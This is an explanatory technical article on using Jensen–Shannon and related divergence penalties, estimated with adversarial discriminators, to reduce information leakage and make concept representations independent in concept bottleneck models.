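# Divergence Penalties for Independent and Disentangled Concept Representations

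## What does it mean for a concept representation to be independent?

Concept-based models are neural networks in which certain numbers represent human-understandable properties of the input, called concepts, so that a person can read and change them. These numbers often also encode information beyond their concepts. One remedy is a divergence penalty, a term in the training loss that measures how much two probability distributions differ and that training pushes towards zero. If the two distributions describe a concept's representation in two groups of inputs, a penalty of zero means that nobody can tell from the representation which group an input came from. Researchers differ over which groups to compare, and over whether to compare all the inputs in each group or only those that share the concept.

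The usual starting point is the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this design from earlier work on recognising faces and animals. For example, a classifier of bird photographs might use two concepts, "red breast" and "hooked beak". A concept encoder $g$ maps the photograph $x$ to one number per concept, and a label predictor $f$ maps those numbers to the target label, here the species, so the prediction is $\hat y = f(g(x))$. The photograph affects the prediction only through the concept numbers. An ornithologist who notices that the model has missed a red breast can therefore overwrite that number, which is called an intervention, and use $f$ to compute the species again.

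Koh and colleagues built a model of this kind for 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. Because the attribute labels were noisy, they took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows as black-winged. Fitting $g$ to the concept labels without regard to the species gave a species error of about 24%. Joint training, which minimises the concept loss and the species loss together, reduced this to 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network without concepts. But under joint training the species loss also shapes the concept scores, and nothing prevents the scores from encoding extra information about the species.

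### Scores, embeddings and the residual channel

The simplest concept representation is a single number, either a probability between 0 and 1 or a logit, the unbounded score from which the network computes that probability. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the number with a vector, the concept embedding. For each concept $i$ their network computes a positive vector $\hat c_i^+$, meant for the case where the concept is present, a negative vector $\hat c_i^-$ for the case where it is absent, and a probability $\hat p_i$ of presence. The label predictor receives the mixture

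$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\,\hat c_i^+ + (1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^- .$$

Suppose the network assigns "red breast" a probability of 0.1, but the breast is red. The embedding is then one tenth positive vector and nine tenths negative vector. An expert who sets the probability to 1 switches the embedding to the positive vector alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also made such corrections at random during training so the label predictor would learn to respond to them.

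The network computes both vectors separately for each photograph, so two red-breasted birds have different positive vectors, and even a corrected embedding still holds information from the picture. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) object to embeddings because a vector that only has to encode whether a concept is present can also hold any amount of information about the target label.

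A bottleneck of plain scores cannot reliably predict the target label when the concepts do not determine it. Two species may share a red breast and a hooked beak and differ only in a wing pattern that nobody labelled. Many designs therefore add a residual channel, an unlabelled part of the representation that carries what the named concepts miss. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, write the prediction as $\hat y = f(g(x), r(x))$, where $g$ gives the concept scores and $r$ is the residual. One of their test cases uses images in 100 classes, with 20 broader categories of five classes each as the concepts. Someone who knows only the category can guess the class correctly one time in five, so any accuracy beyond that must come through $r$.

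Koh and colleagues observed that a side path from the input to the prediction makes it impossible to intervene on one concept in isolation. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tension. The residual must carry information about the target label to be useful, but the more the label predictor relies on it, the less correcting a concept changes the output.

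### Leakage

Leakage is information in a concept representation beyond the value of its own concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes it to the training objective. The concept loss requires the "red breast" representation to encode all of the concept, but no term in the objective prevents it from encoding other information too. In the worst case, it could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the loss.

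A concept score can leak extra information even when it is a single number. Suppose a model scores red-breasted birds of one species at 0.95 and those of another species at 0.85. With a cut-off of 0.5, all of them count as red-breasted and concept accuracy is perfect, yet the score identifies the species. Something similar happens in real models. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy from two concept scores that should have allowed only 50%.

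Someone reading the concepts would wrongly take 0.95 as stronger evidence of redness than 0.85. The label predictor's weight on "red breast" also stops measuring how much red breasts matter for predicting the species. In experiments by Mahinpei and colleagues, leaky models did not recover the true importance of the concepts. Parisini and colleagues give a medical example. A tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) correlates with its stage (how far the cancer has spread), but clinicians define and assess the two separately. A "grade" score that partly encodes stage could mislead a doctor who relies on the distinction.

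Someone who corrects a concept's score also erases any other information the score encoded. For example, changing the red-breast score from 0.85 to 1 confirms that the breast is red but removes the hint about the species. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting a concept can therefore make the final prediction worse.

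Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) accepts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage can do harm, but argues that some of it is benign, and often necessary, when the labelled concepts are incomplete. In that case, a model without any leakage would be inaccurate, and its concepts still could not fully explain the target label. This is a strong argument against removing all extra information regardless of the consequences, but it is weaker when the concepts are nearly complete or when the model ought not to use the extra information.

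### Independence, full and conditional

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. For a concept representation $Z$ and some other variable $A$, this means

$$p(z \mid a) = p(z \mid a') \quad \text{for all values } a, a'.$$

A "red breast" representation is independent of species if its distribution is the same for every species, in spread and shape as well as in average. A divergence between the distributions for two species is zero exactly when they are equal, so it can serve as a training loss. Mutual information, which Zabounidis and colleagues use, is likewise zero if and only if the variables are independent. Zero correlation is a weaker condition. If $z$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and $a = z^2$, the two are uncorrelated, although $z$ determines $a$ completely. Mahinpei and colleagues found this problem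 with a method that decorrelates concept representations, where they could still predict each concept from the dimensions assigned to the others.

A concept representation usually should not be fully independent of the target label. Suppose that 80% of the photographs of one species show a red breast and 10% of the photographs of another do. A perfectly accurate score, 1 for a red breast and 0 otherwise, equals 1 at those same rates, so it depends on the species. After the majority vote of Koh and colleagues, each concept is a fixed function of the species, so any representation that is fully independent of the species is also independent of the concept and carries no information about it.

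Conditional independence avoids this. Two variables are conditionally independent when they carry no information about each other once a third is known. With $C$ for the true value of the concept and $Y$ for the target label, the requirement is

$$p(z \mid c, y) = p(z \mid c).$$

Among red-breasted birds, the representation must have the same distribution for every species, and likewise among birds without a red breast. The flawless score meets this requirement because it is 1 for every red-breasted bird, but the scores of 0.95 and 0.85 do not.

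Espinosa Zarlenga and Parisini and colleagues define leakage slightly differently, as an excess of mutual information. A representation leaks label information when $I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, meaning it is more informative about the target label than the true concept is. Conditional independence rules out this excess, but the absence of an excess does not guarantee conditional independence. A blurred representation may lose some information about its concept and gain other information about the species, with no excess in total. Almudévar and colleagues require a stronger condition than either, $I(Z; X \mid C) = 0$. Once the concept is known, the representation must reveal nothing further about the photograph, including its lighting or the bird's pose.

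### Independent of what?

Researchers try to separate a concept from other concepts as well as from the target label, and this raises a similar difficulty. The bird attributes include both breast colour and underparts colour, which Marcou and colleagues point out may depend strongly on each other. A faithful "red breast" representation is informative about underparts colour because having a red breast is itself informative about it. Moreau and colleagues accordingly count information about another concept as leakage only when it exceeds the natural correlation between the two concepts. Parisini and colleagues add that this excess may even improve a model's accuracy, since extra information about "hooked beak" in the "red breast" representation can compensate for a poor beak score. That information also remains when someone edits the beak score.

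Researchers disagree about whether the residual channel should be independent of the concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues aim for full statistical independence, because a residual that encodes "red breast" lets the label predictor bypass the concept. Marcou and colleagues hold that the residual should be neither independent of the concepts nor redundant with them. Their model treats concept scores and residual scores as jointly Gaussian, and when a concept is corrected, it recomputes the distribution of the residual given the corrected value. If the residual were independent, the correction would not change that distribution. Which behavior is preferable depends on the purpose of the edit. A user who wants to know what the red breast alone contributes to the prediction needs everything else to stay fixed. But if the aim is to identify the species correctly, the correction is new evidence about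 the bird, and the model should also update its estimate of an unlabelled wing pattern that tends to accompany red breasts.

A concept may also have to be independent of where an image comes from. In *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that the accuracy of existing concept models on the bird data fell from about 80% to about 66% when the backgrounds changed. They train concept embeddings to have similar distributions in a labelled source domain and an unlabelled target domain, but argue that requiring identical distributions is too strict. In their example, 19% of the birds in one domain are mainly brown, compared with 17% in the other, so identical distributions would make the predicted shares equal even though the true shares differ. Conditioning on the concept would in principle remove this conflict, but the target domain has no concept labels,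 so they allow small differences between the distributions instead.

The purpose of making concepts independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender is fairness. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) classified photographs of people into 200 activities through concepts that were mostly objects and places, such as "kettle" or "piano". They measured bias amplification, which is how much more a model's predictions reveal about gender than equally accurate predictions with random errors would. It was 8.19% with the concepts and 8.68% for a network that used the same image features without them. The small difference suggests that gender information was passing through concepts that have little to do with gender.

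### Two meanings of "concept distribution"

All these definitions concern the distribution of one concept's representation over a population of inputs. Parisini and colleagues plot such distributions as histograms over a test set. In a model that passes only binary concept values to its label predictor, a concept's scores cluster near 0 and 1, apart from a group of uncertain cases around 0.5. In a jointly trained model with weak concept supervision, the same concept's histogram looks more like the distribution of the target label.

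Some authors use similar words for the concept probabilities of a single input. *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) predicts concepts twice, from an image and from its accompanying text, and penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions. Each concept has its own yes-or-no distribution, so the probabilities need not add up to 1 across concepts. *ConceptVAE* (2025), a model for ultrasound images of the heart, instead spreads a total probability of 1 over many concepts at each location in the image, and uses a Kullback–Leibler penalty to pull these probabilities towards a preset distribution.

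A penalty that makes image and text predictions agree about one bird has a similar formula to an independence penalty, but a different effect. It does not make "red breast" independent of anything, because both predictions could contain the same hint about the species and still agree perfectly.

### Disentanglement is a different property

In the sense most useful here, a representation is disentangled when each of its parts encodes one factor. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, find no agreed definition in the literature but identify three recurring properties: modularity (each part captures at most one factor), compactness (a single part captures each factor), and explicitness (the whole retains all the relevant information). Some papers, such as *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024), go further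 and equate disentanglement with statistical independence. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, instead define disentanglement by how each factor acts on the observed data, so correlations among the factors do not affect it.

The distinction matters when concepts are correlated. In Almudévar and Ortega's fruit example, a part of the representation that encodes only a banana's shape still helps predict its colour, because most bananas are yellow. Likewise, if red-breasted birds in a collection seldom have hooked beaks, the scores for "red breast" and "hooked beak" will be statistically dependent even if each encodes only its own concept. Almudévar and Ortega therefore replace independence between the parts with a conditional requirement that, once "red breast" is known, its representation must add no information about the beak or any other factor.

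Independence does not guarantee disentanglement either. Suppose the two concepts are independent and each is present in half of the birds. Let one number equal 1 when exactly one of the concepts is present, and another equal 1 when the beak is hooked. These numbers are statistically independent, yet the first represents neither concept. A penalty on their dependence would already be zero, and only a comparison with the concept labels would reveal the problem.

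## How does Jensen–Shannon divergence measure dependence?

Kullback–Leibler divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) and total variation can all serve as an independence penalty. JS is attractive as a training loss because it is never infinite and because, for two equally common groups, it equals the mutual information between the representation and the group.

### Three ways to compare two distributions

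Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions of a "red breast" score in two species. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z p(z)\log_2\frac{p(z)}{q(z)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous scores. It averages, over scores drawn from $p$, the logarithm of how much likelier each score is under $p$ than under $q$. The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose half the birds of one species have red breasts, none of the other species do, and the score is a flawless 1 or 0. A score of 1 occurs under $p$ but never under $q$, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ is only 1 bit.

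JS compares each distribution with their equal mixture instead of with the other distribution:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

The mixture $m$ is the distribution of the score when a fair coin toss decides which species to photograph. Since $m(z)$ is at least half of $p(z)$ and at least half of $q(z)$, neither ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2, so JS cannot exceed 1 bit. In the example above, JS is 0.31 bits whichever distribution comes first. JS is 1 bit whenever the two distributions do not overlap, no matter how far apart they are, which can leave an encoder with almost no gradient.

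Total variation is half the summed absolute difference:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_z |p(z)-q(z)|.$$

Total variation (TV) lies between 0 and 1 and determines how accurately the species can be guessed from the score. If the species are equally common, the best strategy is to guess whichever one makes the observed score more likely. This guess is right with probability $\tfrac12\sum_z\max(p(z),q(z))$, which equals $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, state the equivalent result that the two species' error rates under the best rule add up to $1-\mathrm{TV}$.

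All three measures are f-divergences, meaning that each is an average under $q$ of some convex function of the ratio $p/q$. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that every f-divergence satisfies a data-processing inequality, so anything computed from the score alone differs between the species by no more than the score itself does. This limit applies to a label predictor that receives only a concept representation. Processing can hide a difference, though. If red-breasted birds score 0.95 in one species and 0.85 in the other, the JS among those birds is 1 bit, and rounding the scores to whole numbers reduces it to zero. Reversible changes, such as dividing every score by 100, do not change the divergence, so an encoder cannot lower the exact JS merely by shrinking its embeddings.

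Many papers use natural logarithms, which make the maximum of JS $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ instead of 1. Polyanskiy and Wu also omit the two factors of $\tfrac12$ in the definition, so their JS is twice the usual one. They note that its square root is a true distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. This holds under either definition.

### An example with a single bit

Suppose a concept representation is one bit, equal to 1 with probability 0.8 in class A and 0.2 in class B, and the classes are equally common. In the mixture the bit is 1 half of the time, so

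$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)=0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.278 .$$

Class B gives the same value by symmetry, so JS is about 0.278 bits. The total variation is $\tfrac12(0.6+0.6)=0.6$. The best rule is to guess A when the bit is 1 and B when it is 0, which is right with probability $\tfrac12(1+0.6)=0.8$.

A different representation can allow the same 80% while carrying more than twice the information. Let it reveal the class with certainty in 60% of cases and take one shared, uninformative value in the other 40%. A guesser is right in all of the 60% and in half of the rest, which again makes 80%. But JS is now 0.6 bits. These two representations mark the ends of the possible range. Converted to the usual definition and to bits, the bounds that Polyanskiy and Wu give are

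$$1-h\!\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2}\right)\;\le\;\mathrm{JS}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV},$$

where $h(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ is the entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability $x$.

By the left-hand bound, even a JS as small as 0.01 bits, against a maximum of 1, is compatible with guessing the class correctly almost 56% of the time. Near zero, JS shrinks with the square of the difference between the distributions, so halving a small difference halves the total variation but cuts JS to about a quarter. Xu and colleagues use JS to compare two domains, and in their example 19% of the birds in one domain and 17% in the other are mainly brown. A perfectly accurate "brown" score would then have a JS of only about 0.0005 bits, but it would still let a guesser name the domain correctly 51% of the time.

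### Why JS equals mutual information

Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a joint distribution from the product of its marginals, the separate distributions of each variable. For a representation $Z$ and a label $Y$,

$$I(Z;Y)=\sum_y\sum_z p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y)\,p(z\mid y)}{p(y)\,p(z)} .$$

The factor $p(y)$ cancels inside the logarithm. If $Y$ has two equally common values, then $p(y)=\tfrac12$ and the overall distribution $p(z)$ is exactly the mixture $m$. What remains is

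$$I(Z;Y)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)=\mathrm{JS}(p,q).$$

So the 0.278 bits in the example are also the information that the concept bit carries about the class. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proves the same identity starting from the uncertainty in the label. The two classes are equally likely, so the label has 1 bit of uncertainty before the representation is observed. Once the concept bit is known, the likelier class has probability 0.8, which leaves $h(0.8)\approx 0.722$ bits, a reduction of 0.278. JS cannot exceed 1 bit because no representation can remove more uncertainty than the label had.

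Real labels seldom come in two equal halves. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) gives the general form for any number of classes with frequencies $\pi_y$ and distributions $p_y$:

$$\mathrm{JS}_\pi=H\Big(\sum_y \pi_y\,p_y\Big)-\sum_y \pi_y\,H(p_y)=I(Z;Y),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a distribution. This weighted JS is the entropy of all the scores pooled together, minus the average entropy within a class. Its upper limit is the entropy of the label, which for 200 equally common bird species is $\log_2 200\approx 7.6$ bits.

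The weights change what a penalty measures. If class A makes up only a tenth of the data, the mutual information for the same bit, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, falls from 0.278 to about 0.105 bits. Class B is now the best guess even when the bit is one, since those cases make up 18% of the data for class B and 8% for class A. Seeing the bit therefore doesn't improve on the 90% accuracy of always guessing class B, although the bit still carries information about the class. A training procedure that draws equal numbers from both classes would still penalise the full 0.278 bits. That is often better for a rare group, because under natural weights the group has very little effect on the loss.

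When there are many classes, the average can also hide a single class that differs from the rest. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) uses the weighted JS to measure how separable the classes are in a learned representation, and notes that it compares each class with the mixture, not with each other class. Suppose there are 200 equally common species, and a representation has the same distribution for 199 of them and a completely separate one for the 200th. A classifier could then identify the 200th species without error, but the weighted JS is only about 0.045 bits, out of a possible 7.6.

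The identity extends to conditional independence. In the notation used here, Oda's result reads

$$I(Z;Y\mid C)=\sum_c p(c)\;\mathrm{JS}_{\pi(c)}\big(p(z\mid c,y)\text{ for each }y\big),$$

where the weights $\pi(c)$ are the shares of the classes among inputs with concept value $c$. In words, one computes the JS between species separately for the red-breasted birds and for the others, then averages the two values. The chain rule for mutual information connects this with the information in the true concept:

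$$I(Y;C,Z)=I(Y;C)+I(Y;Z\mid C).$$

Suppose two species are equally common, and red breasts occur in 80% of one and 20% of the other. A flawless score has a JS of 0.278 bits between the species, all of which comes from the concept, so its conditional JS is zero. A leaky score might instead be 0.95 or 0.85 for red breasts and 0.05 or 0.15 for other breasts, depending on the species. This score identifies the species completely, so its JS is 1 bit, of which 0.278 bits still come from the concept and 0.722 bits are leakage.

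This conditional measure cannot detect dependence at a concept value that occurs in only one class. There is no second distribution to compare, and Oda shows that the weighted JS is then zero whatever the representation contains. Two species that never share a concept value would therefore show no conditional dependence, even if the score encoded far more than the concept.

### Joint distributions and total correlation

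JS has a second use, which is easy to mistake for the one just described. Instead of comparing the representation's distributions in two classes, one can compare the joint distribution of two variables with the product of their marginals. A sample from the joint distribution is a matched pair, such as a concept embedding and the label of the same photograph. A sample from the product is a mismatched pair, with the label taken from another photograph chosen at random. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, write this measure as

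$$I_{\mathrm{JS}}(U;V)=\mathrm{JS}\big(p(u,v),\;p(u)\,p(v)\big).$$

The JS divergence between the joint distribution of $U$ and $V$ and the product of their marginals is zero exactly when $U$ and $V$ are independent. It also works for variables that have no classes, such as two embeddings. However, it does not equal the mutual information. For two equally likely classes and a bit that is 1 with probability 0.8 in one class and 0.2 in the other, the four combinations of class and bit have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If class and bit were independent, each combination would have probability 0.25. The JS divergence between these two distributions is about 0.073 bits, while the mutual information is 0.278 bits. For a bit that always identifies the class, the JS divergence is 0.31 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit. A reported "JS penalty" of 0.07 could therefore correspond to two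 quite different amounts of leakage, depending on which JS divergence the paper uses.

$I_{\mathrm{JS}}$ and mutual information usually rise and fall together. In *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) computed both for randomly generated discrete distributions and found an approximately monotonic relationship. Dorent and colleagues derived the tightest possible lower bound on mutual information for a given $I_{\mathrm{JS}}$. In the example, an $I_{\mathrm{JS}}$ of 0.073 bits guarantees at least 0.22 bits of mutual information, not far below the true value of 0.278 bits.

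That guarantee suits Dorent and colleagues' purpose of making representations more informative, because raising $I_{\mathrm{JS}}$ raises the lower bound on the mutual information. An independence penalty lowers $I_{\mathrm{JS}}$, so it would need an upper bound on the mutual information in terms of $I_{\mathrm{JS}}$, and none exists in general. In one of their test families, two variables each take $k$ equally likely values; with probability $\alpha$ they are forced to match, and otherwise they are independent. $I_{\mathrm{JS}}$ can never exceed $\alpha$ bits, but the mutual information keeps growing with $k$. At $\alpha=0.01$ and a million values, the mutual information is about 0.12 bits, more than ten times the limit on $I_{\mathrm{JS}}$. An encoder that memorised one photograph in a hundred would produce this kind of dependence, which only an $I_{\mathrm{JS}}$ of exactly zero rules out.

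For more than two variables, the corresponding quantity is the total correlation,

$$\mathrm{TC}(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(z_1,\dots,z_k)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i=1}^k p(z_i)\Big)=\sum_{i=1}^k H(Z_i)-H(Z_1,\dots,Z_k).$$

The entropy formula applies to discrete variables and gives the number of extra bits needed to describe the variables separately rather than jointly. Total correlation is zero only if all the variables are jointly independent, and for two variables it is the ordinary mutual information. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with JS gives a bounded version. If each $Z_i$ is a whole concept embedding, the measure includes only dependence between embeddings, not dependence among the numbers inside one embedding.

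Checking variables in pairs is not enough, because they can be independent in every pair but dependent as a group. Suppose again that two independent concepts are each present in half of the birds, and that a third bit equals 1 when exactly one of them is present. Any two of these three bits are independent, so every pairwise mutual information is zero. Yet any two of them determine the third, and the total correlation is 1 bit. If the third bit is the target label, neither concept alone gives any information about it, but the two together determine it. Penalising each concept's dependence on the label separately would miss this.

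Guessing accuracy can also fail to reflect added information. Polyanskiy and Wu describe how a dependence measure based on total variation gets "stuck". Suppose two concept bits each match the class 80% of the time, with independent errors. The guesser follows the bits when they agree, but the evidence cancels out when they disagree, so accuracy stays at 80%, as with one bit, and total variation stays at 0.6. Mutual information still rises, from 0.278 to about 0.46 bits. A third such bit breaks the ties and raises accuracy to almost 90%.

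### Different distributions are not independent variables

Two concepts can be completely dependent even when the divergence between their distributions, which measures how far apart they are, is large. Let $Z_1$ be standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $Z_2=Z_1+10$. The two marginal distributions barely overlap. By the formula for normal distributions in Polyanskiy and Wu, their total variation is above 0.999999, and someone guessing whether a number came from $Z_1$ or $Z_2$ would be wrong about three times in ten million. But each variable determines the other, since subtracting 10 from $Z_2$ gives $Z_1$.

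Conversely, two independent standard normal variables have identical marginals, and the divergence between those marginals is zero. The size of that divergence and the strength of the dependence can occur in any combination:

| Relation between $Z_1$ (standard normal) and $Z_2$ | JS between the two marginals | JS between joint and product |
|---|---|---|
| $Z_2$ is an independent standard normal | 0 | 0 |
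| $Z_2=Z_1$ | 0 | 1 bit |
| $Z_2$ is an independent normal with mean 10 | just under 1 bit | 0 |
| $Z_2=Z_1+10$ | just under 1 bit | 1 bit |

A loss that rewarded a large divergence between the marginals of two concepts would not make the concepts independent. The network could satisfy it by adding a constant to one concept's scores, without changing the information they carry. To make the concepts independent, the loss must minimise the divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their marginals.

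Comparing one representation's distributions across classes measures dependence because only the label differs between them. Comparing the "red breast" scores with the "hooked beak" scores does not, because those distributions belong to different representations. If 10% of birds have red breasts, 90% have hooked beaks, and both scores are perfectly accurate, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their marginals is 0.53 bits. The features are independent if 9% of birds have both, and dependent if 10% do, since every red-breasted bird then has a hooked beak, but the marginals and their divergence are the same in both cases.

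## How does a discriminator turn the divergence into a training loss?

The JS values in the examples so far came from known probabilities. For a real encoder, the distribution of the embeddings is unknown, and we have only a sample of it, the embeddings of the photographs in the dataset. The usual solution is a discriminator, a classifier that receives an embedding and estimates which of two groups it came from. The best possible discriminator has a higher loss when the two groups' distributions are more similar, so the encoder can reduce the divergence by raising that loss.

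### Why not estimate the divergence directly?

For a single score, a histogram would be enough to estimate JS. One could divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, count the birds of each species in each bin, and put the frequencies into the formula. But for an embedding of 16 numbers, ten bins per number give $10^{16}$ cells, and the bird dataset has fewer than 12,000 photographs. If the embeddings are well spread out, hardly any two birds share a cell, so the histograms of the two species barely overlap and the estimated JS is close to 1 bit even when the true distributions are identical.

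Dorent and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour and kernel density estimators, which don't use fixed bins, scale poorly with the number of dimensions too. Histogram counts also give the encoder no gradient, because a small change to an embedding usually leaves it in the same cell and the counts unchanged.

### The loss of the best discriminator

Let $D(z)$ be the probability, according to the discriminator, that embedding $z$ came from the group with distribution $p$ and not from the group with distribution $q$. If both groups are equally common, the discriminator's cross-entropy loss is

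$$\mathcal L(D)=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{p}[\log D(z)]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{q}[\log(1-D(z))].$$

At any one $z$, the contribution to this loss is $-\tfrac12\,[\,p(z)\log D(z)+q(z)\log(1-D(z))\,]$. Setting its derivative with respect to $D(z)$ to zero gives $p(z)/D(z)=q(z)/(1-D(z))$, and therefore

$$D^*(z)=\frac{p(z)}{p(z)+q(z)}.$$

Since $p+q$ is twice the equal mixture $m$, the best discriminator outputs $D^*=p/(2m)$, and $1-D^*=q/(2m)$. Substituting these into the loss yields

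$$\mathcal L(D^*)=\log 2-\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)-\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)=\log 2-\mathrm{JS}(p,q).$$

A discriminator that assigns each class a probability of 0.5 for every embedding has a loss of $\log 2$, or 1 bit. The best discriminator's loss is lower by exactly the JS. In the earlier example, the concept bit equals 1 with probability 0.8 in class A and 0.2 in class B. The best discriminator assigns class A a probability of 0.8 when the bit is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0. Its loss is 0.722 bits, which is 0.278 bits below 1 and matches the JS computed for that example.

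Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) derived this result in *Generative Adversarial Nets* to train a generator network, which produces artificial images while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their objective is the loss above multiplied by −2, so its value at the best discriminator is $-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JS}$. The real images are fixed, so the generator can change only the distribution of artificial images, whereas a concept encoder produces the embeddings of both groups and can move either towards the other.

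### An imperfect discriminator underestimates the divergence

Any discriminator other than $D^*$ has a higher loss, so in general

$$\log 2-\mathcal L(D)\;\le\;\mathrm{JS}(p,q).$$

The shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true group probabilities from the discriminator's estimates. If the discriminator in the example is underconfident and outputs 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, its loss is 0.854 bits and the estimated JS is 0.146 bits, about half the true value. An overconfident discriminator that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.34 bits, which gives an impossible JS estimate of −0.34 bits.

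An independence penalty pushes this lower bound down, but the JS divergence can still be large when the bound is small. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) makes this point about generative models and recommends keeping the discriminator close to its optimum. A low estimate can mean that the groups have become similar or only that the discriminator is weak. If the discriminator is weak, a probe may still recover the information afterwards.

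The inequality holds for the expected loss over all possible inputs. On the training photographs, a large discriminator can memorise which embedding belongs to which group, and the estimate may then exceed the true JS. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would cause such overfitting.

### Estimates of other divergences

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, showed that the same approach works for every f-divergence. They build on an earlier estimation method and use the bound

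$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_p[T(z)]-\mathbb E_q[f^*(T(z))],\qquad f^*(t)=\sup_u\,\{ut-f(u)\},$$

where $f$ is the convex function that defines the divergence and $T$ is a neural network. The bound holds because a convex curve lies above all of its tangents. For each embedding, $T$ chooses the slope of a tangent, and the best choice is the slope of $f$ at the true ratio $p(z)/q(z)$. Both averages are over samples, so no one needs a formula for $p$ or $q$. For JS, the best $T$ is $\log(2D^*)$, so the ordinary discriminator is a special case.

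Nowozin and colleagues tested the estimates by fitting a normal distribution to a one-dimensional mixture of several normals, a problem where they could also compute the divergences numerically. The smallest achievable JS was 0.1280, while the trained network's estimate was 0.1226, about 4% lower. For the Jeffrey divergence, a symmetric version of Kullback–Leibler, the estimate was about 10% lower. This numerical check is not available for high-dimensional embeddings.

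They also found that the choice of divergence strongly affected which normal distribution the model learned, because no normal distribution could match the mixture exactly. The choice is likely to matter for concept encoders too. The usual f-divergences are all zero when the two groups have equal distributions, but an encoder that must also predict the concepts often cannot reach zero. Different divergences can then lead to different compromises between matching the distributions and predicting the concepts.

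### One training step

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) applied a discriminator to the internal features of a classifier. They wanted to train the classifier on labelled images from one source, such as computer-generated pictures, and use it to classify unlabelled images from another. The network therefore had to learn features that are useful for classification but do not reveal an image's source.

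Applied to concepts, a training step starts with a batch containing equal numbers of photographs from both groups. The encoder computes their embeddings, and the discriminator estimates the group of each. The discriminator's parameters $\theta_D$ then move in the direction that lowers its loss $\mathcal L_D$, as in any classifier:

$$\theta_D\leftarrow\theta_D-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_D}\mathcal L_D ,$$

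where $\alpha$ is the step size. The encoder's parameters $\theta_E$ move so as to lower the ordinary task loss, which covers the concepts and the target label, but to raise the discriminator's loss:

$$\theta_E\leftarrow\theta_E-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_E}\big(\mathcal L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\mathcal L_D\big).$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the discriminator's loss counts against the task loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes a convenient way to implement the minus sign, using a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer has no trainable parameters. It leaves the embedding unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass. Standard training software can then update the encoder and the discriminator together.

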